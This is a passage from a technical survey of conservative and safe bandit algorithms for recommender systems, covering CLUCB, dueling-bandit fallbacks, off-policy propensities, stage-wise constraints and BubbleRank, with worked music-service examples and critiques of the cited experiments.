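Kazerouni and colleagues tested CLUCB on artificial data. They drew 100 items at random, each with four features, and used the tenth-best item as the baseline. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, and δ was 0.001. They ran CLUCB for 40,000 rounds at several tolerances, alongside the same learner without a filter, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs.

At first, CLUCB shows only the baseline's item and loses the same amount each time, so its regret per round is flat. This phase lasts longer at smaller tolerances. The regret per round then falls towards that of the unconstrained learner, and by round 40,000 it is closest at the larger tolerances.

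CLUCB does better in the early rounds. The unconstrained learner starts by showing some very poor items, so its regret per round is at first much higher than the baseline's. It also broke the performance constraint in a substantial share of the first 1,000 rounds, most often at small tolerances, while CLUCB never broke it. A company that judges a trial by its first few weeks could therefore prefer CLUCB on results alone.

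These conditions suit the algorithm because the rewards really are weighted sums of the features, it has only four weights to learn, and the items stay the same. The experiment confirms the shape the theory predicts, but gives little indication of how long the flat phase would last on a real service with hundreds of features.

### A less wasteful check

To find out how much of the delay the constraint itself causes, Garcelon and colleagues compared ordinary UCB, Conservative UCB, and a hypothetical version of Conservative UCB that uses the true rewards to check the constraint. The hypothetical version had almost the same regret as ordinary UCB, while the real one had far more. The constraint itself therefore caused little of the delay, and most of it came from the filter's deliberately low estimates of what past trials had earned.

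The Conservative Constrained LinUCB algorithm reduces this pessimism by relying on recorded rewards. Its margin for chance variation in those rewards grows as √m over m trials, regardless of the number of features. CLUCB's margin grows as √(dm) because it has to cover errors in all d weights, so with 100 features it is about ten times larger.

Garcelon and colleagues also change what happens when the learner's first choice fails. CLUCB falls back to the baseline at once. Their algorithm checks every item and, among those that pass, shows the one with the highest optimistic reward, unless the baseline's reward is higher. Suppose the jazz playlist is too risky, but the budget can cover a new pop playlist whose reward lies somewhere between 0.42 and 0.65. CLUCB would show the baseline's playlist and learn nothing, while the new algorithm would try the pop playlist.

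Wu and colleagues suggested showing the item with the highest lower bound in this situation. Doing so builds up the budget quickly, but the item tends to be one whose value the learner has already estimated well. They also argue that this approach improves on falling back to the default by at most a constant factor.

Garcelon and colleagues first tested the changes on ten items whose rewards were either 0 or 1, with averages drawn at random between 0.25 and 0.75. The baseline was the fourth-best item, the tolerance was 5%, and each run lasted a million rounds. They generated 70 such problems, ran each 40 times, and reported the problem where their method had the smallest advantage. On that problem, the new way of counting past trials reduced regret by 43% compared with Conservative UCB, the new way of choosing items reduced it by 12%, and the two together reduced it by more than 51%.

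By contrast, in a linear problem with 30 items and 100 features, where the baseline was the sixth-best item, almost all of the gain came from the choice of item. That choice reduced regret by 38% and matched the version that knew the true rewards. In another linear test, with the third-best item as the baseline, the algorithm showed an item that was neither the learner's first choice nor the baseline's in about 39% of the first 5,000 rounds. CLUCB would have shown the baseline's item in those situations.

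A test closer to recommendation used Jester, a collection of joke ratings. It was limited to the 40 jokes that all of 19,181 users had rated, with 35 features per joke computed from the ratings. In each run, the algorithm had to learn a new user's taste. The baseline was the tenth-best joke, and the tolerance was 1%. Averaged over 100 users, the new algorithm's regret was less than half of CLUCB's.

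In each run, one simulated user saw 100,000 jokes, far more than any real person would rate, and the noise was artificial. The comparison between the two algorithms is fair, but it does not show that either could learn a new user's taste within a realistic number of visits.

The improvement is also mostly empirical. Garcelon and colleagues prove a regret bound of the same order as CLUCB's, with better constants. They cannot prove a larger improvement because their algorithm still relies on the uncertain reward model to estimate the value of its next trial, and because Conservative UCB's worst-case regret was already close to the best possible.

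### Checking the total less often

A company can also speed up learning without raising the tolerance by checking the total only at fixed intervals. Garcelon and colleagues adapt their filter to this case, so that it allows a trial if the service could still meet the limit at the next checkpoint by showing only the baseline's items until then.

Suppose the music service checks its total every 1,000 visits, with a tolerance of 10%. Continuous checking would require nine baseline visits before the first trial. With the checkpoint, the service can start with 100 trials in a row, even if each might earn nothing, because the remaining 900 visits would bring in 450 streams from the baseline's playlist, exactly what the limit requires. In the worst case, both schedules allow the same number of trials, but the checkpoint lets the service run them first and use what it learns for the rest of the interval.

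If the interval between checkpoints is long enough, the constraint adds no regret to Garcelon and colleagues' bound. The required interval grows roughly as 1/α³, so a strict limit (small α) requires very rare checks. In a simulation of 20,000 rounds, the difference from unconstrained UCB shrank as they spaced the checkpoints further apart. Some of it remained even with a single check at the end, because the filter still uses pessimistic estimates of the value of trials.

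The lower bound from Wu and colleagues assumes only that the constraint holds in the last round, so checking it only at the end does not improve the worst case. The two results are compatible, because over a long interval the ordinary regret from learning exceeds the regret added by the constraint anyway. In practice, timing matters a great deal. Wu and colleagues compared Conservative UCB with Unbalanced MOSS, which aims to meet the constraint only at the end. The default had a reward of 0.5, and the four alternatives had rewards of 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. Unbalanced MOSS explored early and had significantly lower regret, but it violated the constraint in the early rounds.

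The company has to fix the interval between checks, or at least a minimum, before learning begins. Garcelon and colleagues point out that if a manager might look at any moment, the algorithm must be as cautious as if there were a check on every visit.

### When reward is not a weighted sum

CLUCB and its successor both rely on a linear reward model. Suppose listeners stream music of medium tempo but skip anything very slow or very fast. A single weight on tempo can't describe this preference, so a filter that assumes a linear model will misjudge very slow and very fast playlists. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2025), in *Conservative Contextual Bandits*, argue that non-linear relationships like this are common in practice and make the earlier UCB methods ineffective. They develop conservative algorithms for non-linear rewards and report significantly better results than the existing baseline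 on real-world data, while maintaining the performance guarantee.

They require the learner's total cost to be at most (1 + α) times the baseline's. If cost is 1 when a listener ignores a playlist and 0 otherwise, the music service's baseline has a cost of 0.5 per visit. A 10% tolerance allows a cost of 0.55, which corresponds to 0.45 streams per visit, the same limit as before.

The two match only because the stream rate is 50%. If users of an advertising service click on 5% of what they see, the baseline's cost is 0.95 and the cap is 1.045, so even a learner that never gets a click, with a cost of 1, satisfies it. If the baseline succeeds 90% of the time, its cost is 0.1 and the cap is 0.11, so the learner must succeed at least 89% of the time. A limit on lost reward would allow 81%. In this second case, a trial that might fail completely needs 89 baseline visits under the cost version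 and nine under the reward version. A company that switches versions therefore has to choose α again.

### When rewards follow no fixed distribution

These results all assume that a playlist's expected reward in a given context stays the same. But a holiday or a new hit can change what people stream within days, making data from earlier trials misleading.

Wu and colleagues' version for arbitrary rewards still stays within the limit, but their bound on the extra loss rises from the order of K/(αμ₀) to K/(αμ₀)², ignoring logarithmic factors. After t rounds, a learner facing arbitrary rewards may fall behind by an amount that grows roughly as √(Kt), while the tolerance allows a loss of αμ₀t. The allowed loss is smaller at first and exceeds the possible loss only after t reaches about K/(αμ₀)². For the music service with ten new playlists, that is 4,000 visits at a tolerance of 10% and 400,000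 at 1%, before counting the large constants in the actual bound. Wu and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm or proof could lower the bound.

Later work replaces the percentage limit with a cap on the total expected loss against the baseline. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) presents COMPASS-Hedge, an algorithm that starts close to the baseline and moves away as evidence against it builds up. Its expected loss against the baseline grows at most as log² T. Its regret against the best fixed option grows roughly as √T when rewards change, and only as a power of log T when rewards have a fixed distribution and one option is clearly best. The algorithm needs no advance information about which case applies.

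COMPASS-Hedge needs full feedback: after each round, it must learn what every option would have earned. An investment fund can see the returns of assets it did not buy, but a recommender that shows a listener one playlist does not learn how they would have responded to the others. The guarantee under changing rewards also assumes that the environment reacts only mildly to the learner's past choices.

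*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*, a later paper by the same three researchers, extends the idea to more limited feedback. Its algorithm, DUET, chooses a set of items to show in each round, such as those filling several slots on a page, and observes the result of each one. DUET's expected loss against the baseline grows only as log T, which doubles when the number of rounds, T, rises from 1,000 to a million.

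DUET follows the learner with some probability, initially one half, and the baseline otherwise. It also has a budget for the learner's estimated regret against the best fixed choice. Two tests adjust the probability and the budget.

- If the learner's estimated regret exceeds the budget, DUET doubles the budget and restarts the learner with a smaller share of the rounds.
- If the baseline falls behind the best fixed choice by more than four times the budget, and the learner has stayed within its own budget, DUET doubles the learner's share.

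The factor of four offsets the risk of giving the learner a larger share. When DUET doubles the share, the baseline is at least four budgets behind the best choice and the learner is at most one behind, so the learner leads the baseline by at least three. With the larger share, the learner could lose about one budget before the first test stops it. Doubling the share doubles the weight of that loss to about two budgets, which is still less than the learner's lead. Only the first period after each restart has no earlier gain to offset its loss, and that loss is small because the learner's share is small. The total loss grows logarithmically, as does the number of restarts.

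Unlike Wu and colleagues' version, DUET does not require the baseline to earn a constant reward. But its guarantee covers the expected loss at any date fixed in advance, so a particular run may do worse. The guarantee also compares the learner with fixed choices and a fixed baseline, not with a rule like the music service's, which picks a different playlist for each listener.

DUET's main requirement is that the baseline shows every item with positive probability, though it need not show every combination. For example, a baseline that randomly shows either items 1 and 2 or items 2 and 3 gives DUET enough data to estimate the pair 1 and 3. If some items never appear, keeping the loss against the baseline logarithmic can force regret on the order of T/log T against the best choice, which is almost as bad as not learning at all.

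A fixed rule fails this requirement because it shows only the playlist it selects. A baseline that picks at random from ten playlists on 5% of visits meets it, but each playlist may then have a probability of only 0.005. DUET's regret bound for rewards with a fixed distribution is inversely proportional to the lowest such probability, so a probability of 0.005 multiplies the bound by 200.

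## What replaces a rejected recommendation, and what the learner records

When CLUCB's filter rejects a candidate, the listener sees the baseline's playlist. Other systems handle a failed check differently, and the method affects both what the user sees and what the learner can learn from the visit. Much of the work on this comes from reinforcement learning, where an action also changes later situations, and especially from machine control. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort the methods that guarantee safe actions into masking, replacement and projection. Recommenders also often use mixing.

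- **Masking** removes every failing item before the learner chooses. The service then scales up the learner's probabilities for the remaining items until they add up to 1.
- **Substitution**, which Krasowski and colleagues call replacement, lets the learner choose first and shows the baseline's item if the choice fails. Some versions draw a permitted action at random instead.
- **Projection** moves a rejected candidate to the nearest permitted action.
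- **Mixing** follows the learner with probability w and the baseline otherwise, with w low enough for the combination to meet the limit.

Suppose that on one visit the learner would pick the jazz playlist with probability 0.5, a pop playlist with 0.3 and the baseline's playlist with 0.2, and that jazz fails the check. The table gives the probability that the listener sees each playlist.

| Response | Jazz | Pop | Baseline's playlist |
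|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Masking | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Substitution | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Projection, if pop is nearest to jazz | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Mixing, with w = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.6 |

Masking keeps the learner's relative preferences, so pop remains one and a half times as likely as the baseline's playlist. Garcelon and colleagues' algorithm is similar but not random: it picks the most promising item among those that pass. Masking requires more checks than substitution, which checks only the candidate. A service with 100,000 playlists would have to check all of them on every visit, or first draw up a shortlist. Krasowski and colleagues add that masking needs a reasonably large permitted set, because a learner with only one or two permitted actions cannot discover which actions are best.

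In their own tests, on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, all the methods kept the system safe, and replacement performed best on average over five learning algorithms. Software can use a physical model of those systems to verify an action in advance. A recommender has only estimates of how people will respond, so the methods may rank differently there.

Mixing doesn't keep jazz off the page. It limits the average, which is enough if the company's limit applies to expected reward. If the baseline earns r₀ and the learner's policy earns at least L, which is below the limit, the largest permitted weight is

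w = α × r₀ / (r₀ − L).

With a baseline reward of 0.5, a tolerance of 10% and L = 0.3, the service can follow the learner on 25% of visits. With L = 0, it can do so on 10% of visits, the same share as in Zonlex's A/B test. A rule that no child may see an explicit playlist needs masking or substitution, because any positive w would sometimes break it.

### Separate items and continuous actions

Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, and Krasowski and colleagues note that discrete actions may not have one. The music service could calculate distances between playlists using their features, but the result would depend heavily on which features it used. If it used only tempo, the closest permitted option to a slow jazz playlist might be a meditation recording.

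Some recommender decisions are on a continuous scale. Suppose the music service also chooses what share of its home page to give to podcasts. The baseline's share is 20%, the filter allows up to 30%, and the learner proposes 45%. Projection gives 30%. The service could also take a weighted average of the baseline's and learner's shares, and a weight of 0.4 on the learner's would give 30% too.

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, use this kind of average for control tasks. Their method, AutoSafe, calculates

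action = (1 − λ) × learner's action + λ × safe action,

and raises λ as the risk increases, so that the correction starts before the system reaches its limit. It also makes exploration less variable. At λ = 0.6, the random variation in the learner's action shrinks to 40% of its usual size. AutoSafe requires that any action between two valid ones is also valid. A page with 25% podcasts lies between pages with 20% and 30%, but there is no playlist halfway between jazz and pop. For a catalogue of separate items, the service has to mix the probabilities instead.

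Projection also hides information from the learner. Proposals of 45% and 90% podcasts both become 30%, so listeners respond to the same page. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. The learner can't tell from the response that 90% was much further from the permitted range. A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the size of the correction, and the paper cites evidence that this often works better than a constant penalty or none. Krasowski and colleagues point out that projected actions also pile up at the boundary, so the music service would learn a lot about pages with exactly 30% podcasts and relatively little about pages with 25%.

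The same problem is more severe with substitution. Cao and colleagues observe that once a filter switches to a fixed fallback, the action no longer depends on the learner's policy, so the learner can infer little from the result about how to avoid the next rejection.

Masking, substitution and mixed probabilities therefore suit a catalogue of separate items. Projection and averaged actions suit quantities such as the share of podcasts, a price or the number of notifications per week.

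### Recording the item that the user saw

The service built by Agarwal and colleagues relies on off-policy evaluation, which takes the visits where the new policy would have made the recorded choice and divides each reward by its propensity. The estimate is right only if the propensity is the probability that the whole system, including the filter, would make that choice.

Suppose the learner proposes playlist A with probability 0.3 and playlist B with probability 0.7, and the filter always replaces B with A. Every listener sees A, so its propensity is 1. If listeners stream A on half of their visits, 1,000 visits produce 500 streams. An analyst who divides by the learner's probability of 0.3 would estimate about 1,667 streams, or 1.67 per visit. That is 3.3 times the true value, and a visit can produce at most one stream.

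In general, the propensity of an item after filtering is

p(item shown) = Σ (probability of each candidate that leads to that item),

where the sum includes the item itself if it passes the check.

The error is often harder to spot than in the example. In the substitution row of the table, the probability of the baseline's playlist rises from 0.2 to 0.7, while pop stays at 0.3. Using the learner's probabilities would overstate the baseline's value by a factor of 3.5 on such visits and leave pop's unchanged, so the company might conclude that its learner has little to offer. With masking, it would overstate the value of both surviving playlists by a factor of 2 on this visit, and the factor would vary between visits with the share of probability that the filter removed.

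To calculate the propensity, the service has to check every item that the learner might have proposed, not just the candidate. If the filter uses a performance budget, the result also depends on the budget at that moment, so it is safest to store the propensity at the time of the visit. Correct records can't make up for a lack of randomness, though. CLUCB has a single candidate for each visit, so after filtering the listener sees one playlist with probability 1, and every other playlist has a propensity of 0.

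The learner also has to decide which action to associate with the reward. Krasowski and colleagues describe four options:

- the proposed action, with the reward that the executed action earned
- the proposed action, with that reward minus a penalty for triggering the filter
- the executed action, with its reward
- both of the last two records, whenever the filter intervenes.

If the learner proposes B and the listener streams A, the first option credits B with the stream. Markgraf and colleagues analyse this approach as treating the safeguard as part of the environment. Suppose A's reward is 0.5 and B's is 0.2. The learner would come to value B at 0.5, which is accurate while the filter is in place, because proposing B does lead to that reward. But if the company later relaxes the filter, the learner will show B expecting 0.5 and get 0.2.

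A recommender that estimates how much people like each item should therefore learn from the executed action. Krasowski and colleagues expect this option to suit algorithms that can learn from data collected under another policy, and a reward model fitted to individual items can learn from such data. The company can use the separate record of the candidate to see how often the filter intervenes and on which items.

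In Krasowski and colleagues' experiments, a penalty for triggering the filter improved training. Such a penalty is riskier for a recommender whose filter relies on uncertain estimates, because the learner would stop proposing whatever the filter rejects, including items rejected by mistake.

### How rejections preserve themselves

A filter's wrong rejections last longer than its wrong approvals because of the chicken-and-egg problem that Wu and colleagues describe. The filter eventually rejects a wrongly approved playlist as poor results accumulate, but a wrongly rejected playlist isn't shown, so it produces no results that could reverse the rejection.

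Wrong rejections can also be common. Suppose the music service shows each new playlist 25 times and from then on requires the lower end of its ordinary 95% interval to be at least 0.45, so a playlist needs 16 streams to pass. The jazz playlist has a true reward of 0.6, which is better than the baseline, but about 58% of the time it would get 15 streams or fewer and the service would permanently drop it.

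The log can then make the decision look correct. A policy that always shows jazz would match none of the visits after the rejection, so off-policy evaluation would estimate its reward for that period as zero. Showing every item occasionally avoids this, but the service needs many visits to evaluate items it rarely shows. In Agarwal and colleagues' analysis, the error after N visits shrinks in proportion to 1/√(εN), where ε is the smallest probability of any action, so with a tenth of the ε, the service needs ten times as many visits for the same accuracy.

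Some filters are fixed by design. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) presents CALF-Wrapper, which switches at each step between a trained policy and a trusted fallback. It relies on a stored estimate of the trained policy's value, and neither the estimate nor the two policies change after deployment. The wrapper therefore needs little computation, and the fixed design suits its purpose of bringing a control system to a goal and keeping it there. A recommender with the same design would keep any mistake in its stored estimate until the company retrained it.

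A performance budget avoids permanent rejection because each fallback to the baseline adds to the budget. At a tolerance of 10%, the service could try the jazz playlist again after a single fallback, even with only 15 streams in 25 showings. This works only if the learner keeps proposing the playlist, which a penalty for rejections may make less likely. The tolerance α must also be positive, because baseline visits add nothing to the budget when α is 0.

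Mixing also lets the learner keep collecting data on a doubtful playlist, because the playlist still has some chance of being shown. But it means the service keeps showing some bad playlists indefinitely.

### When users only compare two items

The choice of fallback matters even more in the conservative dueling bandits of Deb and colleagues, where the service learns only which of two items the user prefers. In their model, item x beats item y with probability

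1 / (1 + e^−(utility of x − utility of y)).

The natural equivalent of CLUCB's fallback would be to show the baseline's item against itself. The two utilities are equal, so each copy would win with probability 1/2, however good or bad the item is. The budget would still grow, and the learner would eventually get another trial, but the fallback would do nothing to reduce the uncertainty that made the learner fail the check.

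Deb and colleagues use an example to prove that CLUCB's test fails in this setting. At a tolerance of 10%, each item's utility is 0.5 + 0.225u, where u is a random number between 0 and 1. Two items are available in each round, and the baseline always picks the one with the lower u. Neither item can be worse than the baseline's pick, so every choice satisfies the constraint. The company also knows the baseline's exact utility.

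But the 0.5 is common to both items and cancels out of every comparison. However much data the learner collects, its confidence set includes a model in which the common part is 0 and an item's utility is 0.225u. CLUCB's test uses the worst model in the set, under which any pair's value is at most 0.225, while the requirement is at least 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Each trial appears to fall short by at least 0.225. A fallback adds at most 0.0725 to the budget, so the learner needs more than three fallbacks for every trial, no matter how long it runs. Deb and colleagues prove the looser bound that, for any tolerance α, fallbacks make up at least (1 − α)/2 of all rounds. Since fallbacks never become rare, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

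The example rules out only the unchanged test. Deb and colleagues point out that if a company knows the baseline's utilities, it could instead measure each pair relative to the baseline. The common part would then cancel out of the check too.

### A fallback that still teaches

Their own solution does not need absolute utilities. It uses the score introduced earlier, an item's probability of beating the best one available, and counts only the better item of each pair towards the constraint. Any pair that includes the baseline's item therefore scores at least as well as the baseline, so the service can choose the other item for the information it would provide.

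MaxInP-BC, the algorithm for utilities that are weighted sums of features, works as follows.

1. **Keep the promising items.** The learner fits the weights to past comparisons and drops any item that is certainly worse than another, according to the confidence set.
2. **Propose an uncertain pair.** From the remaining items, it picks the two whose difference in utility is most uncertain.
3. **Bound the loss.** This uncertainty gives a number c, the most that any promising item's utility can fall short of the best. The better item in the pair then has a score of at least 1/2 − c/4.
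4. **Check the budget.** The pair passes if its guaranteed score and the existing budget together cover (1 − α) times the baseline's score.
5. **Fall back with a partner.** If the pair fails, the user sees the baseline's item next to the promising item whose comparison with it is most uncertain.

Suppose the baseline's score is 0.4 and the tolerance is 10%, so the required score is 0.36. If c is 0.4, the pair has a guaranteed score of 0.4 and passes with an empty budget. If c is 1, the guaranteed score is 0.25 and the pair falls short by 0.11. Each fallback adds 0.04 to the budget, so three fallbacks are enough to cover the shortfall.

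These fallbacks are useful because of the option they pair with the baseline's playlist. If the learner is unsure how jazz compares with folk, it must also be unsure how at least one of them compares with the baseline's playlist, because otherwise it could work out the answer from those two comparisons. Deb and colleagues prove that the fallback comparison always has at least half the uncertainty of the rejected pair, so each fallback reduces the kind of uncertainty that caused the rejection.

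With probability at least 1 − δ, MaxInP-BC satisfies the constraint in every round and falls back only a limited number of times. The constraint's contribution to the regret bound doesn't grow with the number of rounds, but it grows as 1/α² when the tolerance α shrinks. It also increases sharply if utilities can differ widely, because many comparisons then have a predictable winner and carry little information. The company doesn't need to know the baseline's score, only a limit on how far the baseline's utility can lie below the best item's.

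The partner has to pass only the first step, which removes items that are certainly worse than another. This is acceptable for a limit on lost performance, because the baseline's item protects the pair's score, but it would not be for a limit on harm, because an unsuitable playlist is still unsuitable when shown beside a good one. A service with both limits would have to remove harmful items before choosing the partner.

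A second algorithm, BTIGW-BC, handles more general utility functions. It uses a prediction method with a known bound on its total error and draws items at random, giving lower probabilities to those it predicts to be worse. A normal round shows two independent draws, while a fallback round shows the baseline's item and one draw. The algorithm has no confidence set for judging each pair, so it checks whether the accumulated budget covers a bound on the total regret so far. If the draw in a fallback round is the baseline's own item, the learner gains no information from that round.

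### The dueling algorithms in simulation

Deb and colleagues tested both algorithms on artificial data, running each on 50 random problems for 10,000 rounds. They measured safety as the total score of the better displayed items divided by the baseline's total score. The constraint requires this ratio to stay at or above 1 − α. The ratios in the table are averages over the 50 problems.

| | MaxInP-BC | BTIGW-BC |
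|---|---|---|
| Utility function | Weighted sum of 10 features | One of 64 random quadratic functions of 5 features |
| Items available per round | 50 | 40 |
| Share of items better than the baseline's | 14% | 10% |
| Tolerance (α) | 5% | 2% |
| Lowest ratio allowed | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Lowest ratio without the constraint | 0.839 | 0.862 |
| Lowest ratio with the constraint | 0.991 | 1.014 |
| Regret compared with the unconstrained learner | 1.39 times | 2.69 times |
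| Regret of always choosing the baseline, compared with the conservative algorithm | 3.5 times | 2.47 times |

The unconstrained learners were below the limit for roughly the first 100 rounds in the linear test and the first 190 in the other. Both conservative algorithms avoided this early loss and still had much lower regret than the baseline. In tests with other settings, their average ratios never fell below the limit. BTIGW-BC matched or beat its unconstrained counterpart when the tolerance was at least 5% or only 10 items were available.

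The algorithms were also more cautious than the constraint required. MaxInP-BC lost less than one of the five percentage points it was allowed to lose, and BTIGW-BC never fell below the baseline on average. As with Conservative UCB, some of the extra regret probably comes from pessimistic estimates rather than the limit itself.

An average ratio can hide individual runs that break the constraint. The proofs also do not cover the versions that Deb and colleagues tested, which used smaller safety margins to improve performance. MaxInP-BC, for example, ran with a confidence radius only 5% as large as the theory requires. The researchers chose these settings on separate simulated problems, looking for the lowest regret that still met the constraint. A company would need a realistic simulation of its users to do the same, because testing too small a margin on real visitors risks the losses that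 the constraint is meant to prevent.

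## Guarantees for each single recommendation and for whole lists

A running budget lets good results on earlier visits pay for a poor recommendation now. The stage-wise constraint removes this option by applying the tolerance to each visit separately. On every visit,

expected reward of the item shown ≥ (1 − α) × expected reward of the baseline's item.

With a baseline reward of 0.5 and a tolerance of 10%, the floor is 0.45. A playlist with a lower bound of 0.44 fails this check, however well the learner has done so far. Under a running budget, each showing of the same playlist uses only 0.01 of the budget, and a single baseline visit adds 0.05, enough for five showings.

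In *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, Khezeli and Bitar (2019) introduced this stricter rule and showed that it implies the cumulative one. If every visit meets its floor, the total must also meet the limit.

The company also has to decide what the probability of error covers. Khezeli and Bitar set it separately for each visit. To keep the probability of any breach within 10%, they set it to 0.6/(π²t²) on visit t. This is about 6% on the first visit and 0.0006% on the hundredth, and the sum over all visits never exceeds 10%.

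Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, apply the rule to recommenders, arguing that one terrible film suggestion can change how a user sees a streaming platform. The rule sets a minimum for the expected reward among users with the same features, so a playlist can meet it on every visit even if some of these users hate it. The paper's claim that the rule prevents severe dissatisfaction in every round is therefore too strong.

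### Exploring close to the baseline

The stricter rule makes the chicken-and-egg problem worse. An untested playlist has a lower bound of 0, and showing the baseline's playlist more often no longer earns the learner a trial. Both papers solve this for actions on a continuous scale, such as the share of podcasts on a page. They make a small random change to an action that is already known to be safe:

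action shown = (1 − ρ) × safe action + ρ × random action.

If ρ is small enough, even the worst random action cannot take the reward below the floor. In Moradipari and colleagues' version, the random action has length 1 and the unknown weights have length at most S, so the random action's reward is at least −S. With a constant baseline reward r, the mixture earns at least (1 − ρ)r − ρS, which meets the floor if

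ρ ≤ αr / (r + S).

With r = 0.5 and S = 1, ρ can be at most 1/30 for a tolerance of 10% and at most 1/300 for a tolerance of 1%.

The changes go in random directions, so the responses gradually reveal the effect of every feature. Moradipari and colleagues' main algorithm, SCLTS, uses them as follows.

1. It fits the weights to past responses and builds a confidence set.
2. It keeps only the actions whose lower confidence bound meets the floor.
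3. It draws a set of weights at random from around the estimate and finds the best remaining action under those weights.
4. It shows this action if the data are informative enough in every direction. Otherwise, it shows the baseline's action with a small random change.

The last condition ensures that the filter no longer excludes the best action. Suppose the best action earns 0.6 and the floor is 0.45. If the estimate is within 0.075 of the true reward, and the lower bound is another 0.075 below the estimate, the bound is still at least 0.45. If the baseline is optimal, the best action earns only 0.5, so both margins must shrink to 0.025, which requires about nine times as much data.

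A strict tolerance therefore slows learning, because the random changes must be smaller, which makes their effects harder to detect, and because the estimates may have to be more accurate before the learner can move away from the baseline. Moradipari and colleagues' full bound on the number of visits near the baseline grows as 1/α⁴ if the baseline may be nearly optimal, and as 1/α² if it is clearly worse than the best action. For CLUCB's fallbacks, the rates in the same two cases are 1/α² and 1/α.

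The stricter rule adds little regret in the long run. Khezeli and Bitar's algorithm, SEGE, has an expected regret of order √T log T. Moradipari and colleagues' two algorithms, SCLTS and SCLUCB, have regret of order √T (log T)^(3/2) and √T log T respectively, matching known rates for the same methods without a constraint. Moradipari and colleagues also prove that their algorithms play near the baseline on only about log T visits, compared with √T in Khezeli and Bitar's analysis.

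Khezeli and Bitar compared SEGE with CLUCB in simulation, on a problem with two features, a baseline reward of 2.24 and a tolerance of 20%. SEGE stayed above the floor throughout all 250 runs, while CLUCB fell below it early on. SEGE's regret at first grew faster than CLUCB's, then slowed as the set of safe actions expanded.

Moradipari and colleagues also used two features and a tolerance of 20%. In one test with a baseline reward of 0.5, SCLTS earned about 0.475 per round at first, above the floor of 0.4, and more as its estimates improved. Exploration is unusually easy with two features because a random change of fixed size is spread over only two directions. With 100 features, each direction gets only a fiftieth as much variation.

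If the company does not know the baseline's exact reward, Moradipari and colleagues calculate the floor from the upper bound on that reward, much as Kazerouni and colleagues do for a running total. If the company knows only that the reward is between 0.48 and 0.52, the floor rises from 0.45 to 0.468.

### Why separate items are harder

The music service can replace one of the 30 tracks in the baseline's playlist with a jazz track only if it can edit the playlist. If a playlist's reward is the average of its tracks' rewards, each between 0 and 1, replacing one track lowers the reward by at most 0.033, which is within the 0.05 that a 10% tolerance allows. Most catalogues contain products, films or articles that the company cannot divide in this way.

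Mixing the probabilities instead would meet the floor only on average, so a listener who gets the jazz playlist would have no protection. Without such a compromise, the learner can test only items that it can already show to be safe, using data on similar items. If the jazz playlist has nothing in common with the rest of the catalogue, no algorithm can try it and still guarantee the floor.

### Sharing data between groups

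Data from one group of users can make another group's candidates pass sooner. Lin and Moothedath (2026) study a set of related tasks in *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits*. The tasks could be groups of listeners in different countries. Each group has its own weights on d features, but every group's weights are a combination of the same r patterns, with r much smaller than d. A few patterns, such as a taste for fast music or for familiar artists, might explain most of the differences between countries.

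The Safe-AltGDmin algorithm works in phases. In the first, every group sees the baseline's action with a small random change, and the algorithm uses the combined responses to estimate the shared patterns. In each later phase, it shows each group the action with the highest estimated reward, then updates the estimates. With 10,000 visits per group, the first phase would last 100 visits.

There is no filter after the first phase. The stage-wise guarantee instead requires enough data for accurate estimates, so an error in the model could affect every group at once.

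Lin and Moothedath overstate the benefit of sharing across groups. For G groups with N visits each, they give a regret of order √(rNG), compared with Gd√N if each group learns separately. They get the first figure by treating the overall size of the groups' weights as constant, but they also assume a minimum size for each group's weights, so the overall size must grow with the number of groups. With that growth included, the bound is at least proportional to G√N, so sharing would still remove the factor d, but adding groups would not reduce the regret per group.

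The proof also assumes that the features of the chosen actions are random draws from a normal distribution. Lin and Moothedath acknowledge that this assumption is restrictive after the first phase, when the algorithm chooses actions based on their estimated reward.

Experiments with Safe-AltGDmin used artificial data with 100 groups, 100 features and two shared patterns, and took the fifth-best of ten actions as the baseline. Two methods that shared data but ignored the constraint had lower regret than Safe-AltGDmin but violated the constraint many times. Safe-AltGDmin never violated it. Neither did Moradipari and colleagues' Thompson sampling method, run separately for each group, but it had higher regret than Safe-AltGDmin.

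A second test used MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, with 943 users and 1,682 films. Safe-AltGDmin again had no violations and outperformed the alternatives. However, the test strongly favoured sharing because all five tasks had exactly the same true weights. The noise variance was only 0.000001, compared with 0.25 for a playlist that listeners stream half the time. The first phase also adds random numbers to an item's features, which is possible in a simulation, but the altered features do not correspond to any real film.

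### Ranked lists and BubbleRank

A service can make a small change to a ranked list by swapping two neighbours, even when the items are separate. *BubbleRank* (Li, Kveton and colleagues, 2018) uses such swaps to improve a list from an existing ranking system. The algorithm is named after bubble sort, which orders a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours, and works as follows.

1. On odd-numbered visits, it pairs positions 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on. On even-numbered visits, it pairs 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on.
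2. If it does not yet know which item in a pair is more attractive, it swaps them with a probability of one half.
3. If the user clicks exactly one of the two, that item gains a point over the other.
4. When an item's lead exceeds 2√(n ln(1/δ)), where n is the number of visits that produced a point for the pair, the algorithm puts that item first and stops testing the pair.

People look at higher positions more often. The random swaps put each item in the upper position for about half of the test, so neither has a lasting advantage.

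The safety guarantee limits the number of wrongly ordered pairs, in which the less attractive item is higher on the list. With high probability, no displayed list of K items has more than K/2 wrongly ordered pairs beyond those in the starting list. For ten items, this is five extra pairs out of a possible 45. In a run of n visits with δ = n⁻⁴, the probability that any list exceeds this limit is at most K²/n, or 0.002% for ten items and 5 million visits.

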